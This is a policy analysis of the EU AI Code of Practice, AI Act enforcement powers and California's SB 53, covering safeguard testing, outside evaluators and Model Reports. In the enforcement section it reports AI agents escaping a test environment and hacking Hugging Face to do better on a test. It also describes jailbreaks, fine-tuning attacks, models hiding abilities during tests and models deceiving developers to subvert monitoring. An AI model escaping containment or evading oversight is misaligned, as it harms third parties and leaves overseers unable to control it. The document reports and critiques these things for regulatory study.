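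Testing can narrow the range of reasonable assumptions. If testers attack the safeguards 500 times and succeed five times, the result matches the assumed failure rate of 1%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, and the upper end gives 0.23 events, which is over the limit. If the company runs more tests and sees ten successes in 1,000 attacks, the observed rate is the same, but the upper end falls to about 1.8%, which gives 0.18 events and is within the limit. The interval reflects only chance variation and does not account for real attackers who are more skilled or patient than the testers.

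An average can also hide how failures cluster. The safeguards might let ten attempts through every year. Or they might stop every attempt in 99 years out of 100, but let all 1,000 through in the year someone publishes a universal jailbreak, causing about ten serious events. Both cases average 0.1 events a year over the long run, but most people would find the second much harder to accept. A developer that reported only the average would miss this difference, which is one reason to estimate severity as well as probability.

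The Code doesn't set any of the numbers in this example, including the limit. A limit of 0.2 is quite permissive, because if events occur independently, it allows about an 18% chance of at least one serious event each year. Clymer and colleagues used 0.1% as their example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Whether the two figures are comparable depends on what the company counts as serious.

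The company could also give its estimate in words instead of numbers. Expected rates of 0.1 and 0.5 a year correspond to yearly chances of about 10% and 39%, and someone could call both "unlikely". The expected rate might then rise fivefold without changing the written estimate.

The Code also requires the developer to determine that the overall risk is acceptable, but it does not prescribe a method for combining individual risks. Suppose the company estimates 0.1 events a year from biological misuse and 0.15 from cyberattacks. Each is below 0.2, but the total is 0.25. Adding the estimates makes sense only if the events are about equally bad, and verbal ratings cannot be added at all.

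### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing a model, using it or placing it on the market only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable, so they cannot wait until release to decide. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

If a company does not find its model's risks acceptable, it must take appropriate measures before it goes ahead. It may have to keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. The company must also add safety or security protections and repeat the assessment.

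In the example, the company might offer the model only to vetted customers. If that reduced malicious attempts from 1,000 to 300 a year, the expected number of events would be 0.15 even if safeguards stopped only 95% of them, and the model would pass. The risk would actually be lower, provided that the vetting worked. The company would have to explain in the Model Report why it decided to proceed.

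Raising the limit to 0.6 would be easier. The original model would then pass even on the pessimistic assumption, though the risk would be no lower. The company would have to justify the new limit, record in a changelog how and why it had changed the Framework, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Office could challenge the change, but the Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's consent.

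## What the EU Code requires as evidence that safeguards work

In the invented example of 1,000 malicious attempts a year, the result depended mainly on how often the safeguards failed, so a developer that relies on its safeguards to justify a release needs evidence of their failure rate. The Code has detailed rules on how signatories gather this evidence and what they send to the AI Office, but it sets no pass mark for safeguards.

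### Testing the safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove its protections. The measure also lists eight kinds of safeguard, none of them compulsory, ranging from removing dangerous material from the training data to offering the model only to vetted users at first.

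The evidence a developer needs depends partly on how it releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can filter questions and answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If it publishes the parameters instead, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the developer has to show that protections inside the model survive further training.

Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test their safeguards as broadly and deeply as is appropriate, given how much their finding of acceptable risk depends on those safeguards. This is the Code's most useful rule for models whose dangerous capabilities nobody can exclude, because developers of such models should have to test safeguards much harder than a developer with good evidence that its model is weak.

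The developer must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Past failures therefore matter even after they have been fixed. A signatory in OpenAI's position with ChatGPT agent would have to consider what the seven universal attacks AISI found implied about attacks nobody had found yet. The Code does not specify how to forecast future effectiveness.

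Three general standards apply to all these tests:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the test itself. The developer might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs, and proof that the test questions were not in the training data.
- **External validity:** the result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. The developer might document how the test differs from real use.
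- **Reproducibility:** other people can get the same result with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is probably the hardest to establish for safeguards. Hired testers work for a few weeks, while a determined attacker can keep trying for a year and learn from other attackers.

The testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. For example, typing questions into a chat window is not enough if a scenario involves a well-funded group with programmers. The Code requires methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities during a test.

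Under Appendix 3.4, members of an evaluation team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown for instance by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and engineering help to find faults that make the model look weaker than it is. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

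### Outside evaluators before release

Both a signatory's own staff and independent external evaluators must assess the model. Appendix 3.5 waives the external assessment if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

To use the second exemption, the developer must have started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified those it identified. It must then treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much this uncertainty should affect the decision. A developer could also offer so little money or time that every good evaluator declined, although it would have to justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report.

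The Code's glossary defines independent evaluators as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. They must also be free from the developer's control when they reach their conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. But the developer chooses them, and the definition leaves unclear whether an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer is financially dependent on it.

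The AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence at a workshop in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposal there, and some of their suggestions concerned how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October and described it as its current view, which may change. A public scoring system would make the second exemption harder to abuse, because the Office could more easily show that qualified evaluators had been available.

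Appendix 3.5 does not specify which tests outside evaluators should run and which the developer should run. Outside evaluations must follow Appendix 3, which includes the rule on testing safeguards, so the better reading is that outside evaluators should test safeguards where the developer relies on them. A company might still ask them to measure the model's knowledge of biology and keep most of the attacks on its filters in-house. If its safety argument depends on those filters, outside evaluators should run most of the attacks instead.

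*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, and that the Code does not clarify what "appropriate" access means. The paper proposes a set of access levels to fill this gap. More access should help evaluators avoid missing or overestimating a dangerous capability, but arranging it could strain the company's staff.

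Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a company could train its model on the test questions or fix only the weaknesses that the evaluators had tried. But some safeguards monitor an account over time, which requires storing what the user does. Evaluators who want to test such a safeguard realistically would have to permit this storage.

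### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep gathering information about a model after its release. Unless the model is "similarly safe or safer", this includes giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model produces a chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning), evaluators must be able to see that too.

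Access to both versions is valuable because it lets an outsider see what the safeguards block. A customer who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have answered without its safeguards. The developer can set stricter selection criteria and security rules for the less protected version and can provide access on its own premises.

The developer must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering public safety and not using their findings as a threat. Under its disclosure procedure, the developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days after learning of a finding, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

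Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, has asked for more detailed guidance on outside evaluation before and after release, including "robust safe harbor provisions" for evaluators. The request is reasonable because evaluators' existing protection is a commitment by the company that their findings may embarrass.

After release, records of how people use a model can add to what evaluators find. At the July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, the AI Office presented ways to use these records in risk assessment, according to CADE. They can reveal attempted attacks that no tester thought of, but they are less useful for finding attacks that succeeded without the company noticing.

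### What goes into the Model Report

All this evidence goes into the Model Report, which begins by describing the model, its expected uses and its available versions (Measure 7.1). The core of the report is a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin (Measure 7.2). The developer must also describe how it decided to proceed, and whether and how outside evaluators' findings informed the decision. It can proceed against an evaluator's advice, but the AI Office should be able to see that from the report.

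Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which a developer might use to justify a release by pointing to a competitor that has already released something dangerous. The AI Office told signatories in July that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the Office set strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

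Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For a model that depends on safeguards, one condition might be "someone publishes a universal jailbreak that we cannot fix within a week". This requirement is good because it commits the developer in advance to what would count against its argument. But it also gives the developer a reason to word the conditions vaguely, because "safeguards become materially less effective" covers the same event and is much easier to argue about afterwards.

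Measure 7.3 requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. The comparison is needed to tell whether a model scores low because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards work. Suppose the public version of a model completes 2 of 200 harmless stand-ins for weapons tasks. If the version with the fewest safeguards completes 4, the model is weak at these tasks and the safeguards make little difference. If it completes 120, the low public score is due almost entirely to the safeguards.

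The developer must also provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must describe its safeguards, how they meet the robustness standard, and their limitations. One limitation Samwald and colleagues mention is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of what the testers put in and what the model produced. Five samples are enough to see what kind of test it was, but they reveal little about rare failures. Suppose testers attack the safeguards 1,000 times and succeed ten times. The chance that five random samples include even one success is about 5%:

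1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049.

The AI Office would need about 260 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one successful attack. It can ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, and the developer must also include any runs that materially inform the understanding of the risk. Successful attacks surely qualify, but the developer selects which runs to include.

Measure 7.4 requires the developer to provide any available reports from the outside evaluators, who keep control over publication of their findings. The developer must also describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. An evaluator could then report, for example, that it had only three days and no access to the model without its safeguards.

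Finally, Measure 7.5 covers changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. This matters for safeguards that rely on reading the model's reasoning. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When the report is due

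The developer must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact the report only where national security laws require. The Code does not require the Office to read or approve the report before the release.

A developer can submit the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the justification and the changes to the risk landscape, but can omit the test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks while the Office has the conclusion but not most of the evidence.

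An invented timetable for a model released on Monday 1 March 2027 might look like this, ignoring public holidays:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The company opens a public call for evaluators, for 20 business days |
| 1 February | The evaluators start work, also for 20 business days |
| 1 March | The company releases the model and sends the Model Report or an interim report |
| 22 March | Last day for the full report if the company sent an interim one |
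| 1 September | First regular update, if the company sent the full report on 1 March |

The evaluators finish just as the model goes on sale, so the company has no time to act on their findings before release. To have that time, it would have to start the evaluation before January.

A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool for the model, or the occurrence of a condition the developer itself listed. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. In other cases, it must repeat the assessment and update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", then send the updated report to the Office within five business days of confirming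 it.

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the company has to reassess the risks, but the Code sets no number of days for a new decision and does not suspend sales in the meantime.

A related gap is that a developer can skip the six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, even if the safeguards have weakened. The developer would then have to notice the weakening on its own and recognise that it undermined the justification.

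These rules are still new in practice. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, expected a company to start preparing the first Model Report in spring 2026. The European Commission promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

### How the report compares with a safety case

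Whether a Model Report counts as a safety case depends on the definition. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for engineers, uses the term for anything that purports to argue that a system is safe, whatever its structure or format. A Model Report meets that definition. It does not have to meet the stricter definition from Clymer and colleagues, which includes a probability threshold, because the Code accepts estimates in words.

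| Part of a safety case | What the Model Report contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a stated use | Expected uses, and a claim that the risks are acceptable | A limit set by someone other than the developer |
| An argument | A detailed justification, with the safety margin | A required structure that ties evidence to claims |
| Evidence | Test results, samples and outside evaluators' reports | Full records, unless the AI Office asks for them |
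| Assumptions and doubts | Uncertainties about use, limits of safeguards, conditions that would defeat the justification | A duty to answer objections to the argument as a whole |
| Independent review | Outside tests of the model | A reviewer who judges the whole argument |
| Upkeep | Updates when the justification weakens | A fixed deadline for most of those updates |

The missing structure makes it harder for a reader to check whether each claim has evidence. OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT agent, for instance, rested on separate claims about blocking dangerous help, responding to any that got through, and preventing theft. Testing a filter with thousands of attacks provides evidence for the first claim but almost none for the other two. A structured case would make any lack of evidence for the second claim obvious, but in a long report that justifies the release as a whole, a reader distracted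 by the filter results could easily miss it.

The larger gap is in independent review. Under the *Code of practice for independent safety assessors (ISAs)* from the IET, a British engineering body, an assessor separate from the people who design or run a system judges whether its safety requirements are adequate and whether it meets them. The EU Code does not require outside evaluators to judge either. For example, they can report that safeguards stopped 495 of 500 attacks without considering whether that is good enough. The EU Code also mentions outside assurance of the company's risk management, but only "as appropriate".

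There is some evidence that reviewing the argument itself is worthwhile. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope and its usefulness for decisions. This was one case, and the reviewers set out partly to investigate the value of external review. Outsiders have less opportunity to examine Model Reports this way, because the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

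Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers choose what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her first point is too strong for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office. They must also keep a record of key decisions, which the Office can request. But the Model Report does not specifically require developers to explain why they stopped testing when they did, and a developer that stops attacking its safeguards early will usually find fewer weaknesses.

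The Office is the only outside reader sure to receive the full report. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and for technical staff to be hired faster and paid better. An open letter to EU leaders, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others and summarised by Uuk in November 2026, complained that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. It urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results.

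## What the EU can do when it doubts a developer's claim

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had legal powers to challenge a developer's claim that its model's risks are acceptable. It can demand information, test the model itself, require changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines. A developer decides for itself whether to release a model and hands in its Model Report. It does not have to wait for the Commission, which can react afterwards.

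### What triggers each step

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, sets these conditions:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an interface or to the source code | The information it received is insufficient to assess compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel |
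| 93 | Require measures that reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which includes ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access |

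The Commission does not always have to take these steps in order. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it could fine a company just for ignoring a request, which must set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

Imposing new safeguards is harder for the Commission. Under the Code, the developer must justify its finding that the risk is acceptable. But before the Commission can require a safeguard that the developer has not chosen, it must evaluate the model and find grounds for serious concern, so the burden of justification shifts to the Commission. Article 93 also lets the Commission require compliance without an evaluation, but only with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright. This power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to reduce systemic risk.

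Taking a model off the market is the most drastic step, but the condition for it is vaguer. A court would probably still expect strong evidence that a recall was necessary.

Saturated tests are a problem for the Commission too, because a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. The best evidence from the Commission's evaluators would probably be a successful attack on the model's safeguards, since a developer would struggle to dismiss a universal jailbreak. But the developer might still fix the weakness within days and argue that there was no longer any reason for concern.

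Such a case could end in a settlement. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or measures. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

### When a claim turns out to be wrong

A developer does not automatically owe a fine when its claim proves wrong. If it tested its safeguards carefully and left a reasonable margin, the Commission would have trouble showing negligence. The Commission could still restrict or withdraw the model, because Article 93 does not require fault.

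The largest possible fine is smaller than it may sound. Three per cent of annual turnover is what a company takes in about 11 days. (The €15 million ceiling matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.) Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model. A withdrawal would cost it as much revenue as the maximum fine after

0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 55 days.

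For a company like this, a long withdrawal is a greater threat than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam similarly thinks that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine, and he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

The Commission also needs a way to find out that a claim is wrong. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider under Article 89. Engineers and other insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Members of the public also have a complaints tool, but according to Help Net Security it does not cover model providers' duties, so a citizen who thinks a chatbot's safeguards are inadequate cannot use it to complain about a breach of Article 55.

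The Commission's power to question a company's staff is less clear. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview them during investigations. The briefing on Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them.

### The Hugging Face incident

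Two security failures had already put developers under scrutiny when these powers took effect. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Their aim was apparently to do better on the test. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700.

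On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

Officials quoted in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

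### Two rounds of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers. The briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

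Many of these letters were about copyright and training data rather than dangerous capabilities. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received such questions because they had not published the required summaries and had not taken part in informal talks. A separate set of requests dealt with safety and security. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

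Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the safety questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. These topics are sensible for models whose release depends on safeguards, because a developer's own test results may provide little information about any of them.

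The Commission has not accused anyone of breaking the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which relays the Euronews report and notes that Constantin's outlet had not verified it. But in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later. She told Portuguese journalists that the first step was always to request information.

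By then all the companies had answered the first round, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had corrected their practices. Uuk reported that the Office also asked about new models becoming harder to monitor.

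Virkkunen said the reason for the second round was that the Commission still lacked a complete picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not seem to know what their own agents were doing. If so, even honest answers to more questions will not give the Commission a full account. It would need activity records that the companies may not have examined, or its own tests of how well they monitor their agents.

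By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any formal evaluation under Article 92, any order under Article 93 or any fine under Article 101.

### Does the Act apply during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected" (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

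The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would be a good rule, since a cyberattack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale. But it is hard to find in the exemption, which depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on who suffers harm. The exemption does exclude testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally refers to planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape badly.

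The Commission may have a better argument about models already on sale in the EU. If Sol was one of them when the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could not easily claim an exemption for activity before a model's release. That argument would not help with a model the company had never released.

Signatories of the Code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But if the Act does not apply to testing, the Commission would have trouble fining a signatory for breaking that voluntary promise. A court may eventually have to decide whether the Act applies. Until then, a developer could argue that the powers in the table apply only once a model is released, even though a model that cannot be contained may do harm before anyone decides to release it.

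### Staff and access

Accounts of the AI Office's size vary. In July a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Stan reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. By October The New Indian Express reported around 125 staff in the whole Office. AP described an expansion under way that included 38 additional staff, but Soares reports that those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

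The unit's 36 evaluators might be able to examine roughly 27 models a year if they did nothing else. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about a month, for most evaluations. If four people spent a month on each of the four specified risks, one model would take 16 of the unit's 432 person-months a year. That capacity would be enough to check the leading developers' main releases, but not tens of models that their developers keep changing.

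In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office can also draw on outside experts. Its Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can formally alert the Office, which gives the Commission grounds for an evaluation. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico article, reports that the Office has hired independent researchers, including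 some from METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI researchers brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Expertise is of limited use without access to the model. Before August 2026 the EU depended on developers' goodwill, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* found Anthropic harder to deal with than OpenAI. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's model Mythos after the United States issued export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can now request access under Article 92 and, under Article 101, fine a company that refuses. The threat of a fine is much weaker if the company's own government forbids access, because the company could then deny having acted intentionally or negligently.

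### Dialogue or enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Commission held these dialogues throughout the year before August 2026, and Mätzler, who saw the process from the providers' side, calls the approach "very cooperative".

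There is a reasonable case for this. Developers know far more about their models than the Office does, and a small staff learns faster from engineers who explain their tests than from written replies. Formal requests also make developers more cautious. The briefing on Mondaq advises companies to review their answers thoroughly before submitting them, which is sound legal advice but probably makes the answers less frank.

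The organisers of the open letter to the European Council of November 2026, including Pour Demain, want the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, as Uuk summarises it. Their main complaint is that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. This applies even to computing power, since a developer that understated its training computation might avoid the duties for systemic-risk models altogether.

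The complaint is fair, although the Act already offers a partial remedy. An evaluation under Article 92 would let the Office attack a model's safeguards itself instead of relying on the developer's account of how they performed. The Commission's experience supports using that power. It reportedly judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, and then needed a second round of questions about incidents the companies were already obliged to report. The Commission could carry out an evaluation without accusing the developer of anything.

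Politics may be part of the reason for caution. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an earlier letter urging the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape enforcement for years. The first three months ended in early November, and the Commission was still asking questions.

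## California's SB 53: developers publish a safety framework and must follow it

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, regulates them with a much shorter law than the EU's. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As under the EU Code, developers write their own criteria for dangerous capabilities. But SB 53 does not require them to show, or even to conclude, that the risk left after safeguards is acceptable.

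The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
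- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition covers cyberattacks only when they happen without human oversight, so it arguably leaves out the risk that a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a power grid and directs the attack himself. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers much of the virology information its model provides. The argument is weaker for advice tailored to one person's failed experiment, because no textbook contains that advice.

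### What the framework must describe

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and what mitigations it applies as a result. It must also describe how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the developer's use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and the risks of internal use, such as a model evading oversight.

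SB 53 does not define "adequacy". One company might consider a filter adequate if it stops 90% of attempts at misuse, while another requires 99.9%. Both comply if they describe their approach and follow it.

The rule on third parties is similarly open-ended. A developer must describe how it "approaches" using them, so one that rarely hires outside testers could probably comply by writing that it hires them at its discretion. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

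Developers may also change their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March. For most of that month, customers would be reading a framework that no longer applied. The Attorney General could argue that the published version still bound the company, but the Act has no provision stating this.

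### Reports at release, on internal use and after incidents

Developers owe four kinds of document:

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | In place at all times, with changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model | The public |
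| Summary of internal-use risk | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The same Office |

A small developer's transparency report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information. The developer may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

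The public gets more from this report than the EU Code guarantees, but no California official automatically receives the full evidence. A developer can say that its safeguards performed well against outside attackers without supplying any transcripts.

The summaries of internal-use risk matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. They are confidential, and the Act does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to reject a summary or demand the tests it is based on. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, in early 2026 the Office had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website.

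A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

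If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the relevant facts, and Mondaq notes that the Act does not define "discover". A developer may therefore have longer to report an incident if it monitors its models badly.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone being hurt or losing property. Publication of a universal jailbreak may suddenly invalidate the safety argument for a model that can help make a biological weapon, but SB 53 does not require the developer to report it until harm follows. The EU Code would require the developer to reassess the risk.

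### Broken promises and false statements

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same cap applies if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework.

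A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. The exemption does not cover breaches of the framework. A developer that skips a promised test by honest mistake has still breached its framework, though a court could treat the violation as less severe.

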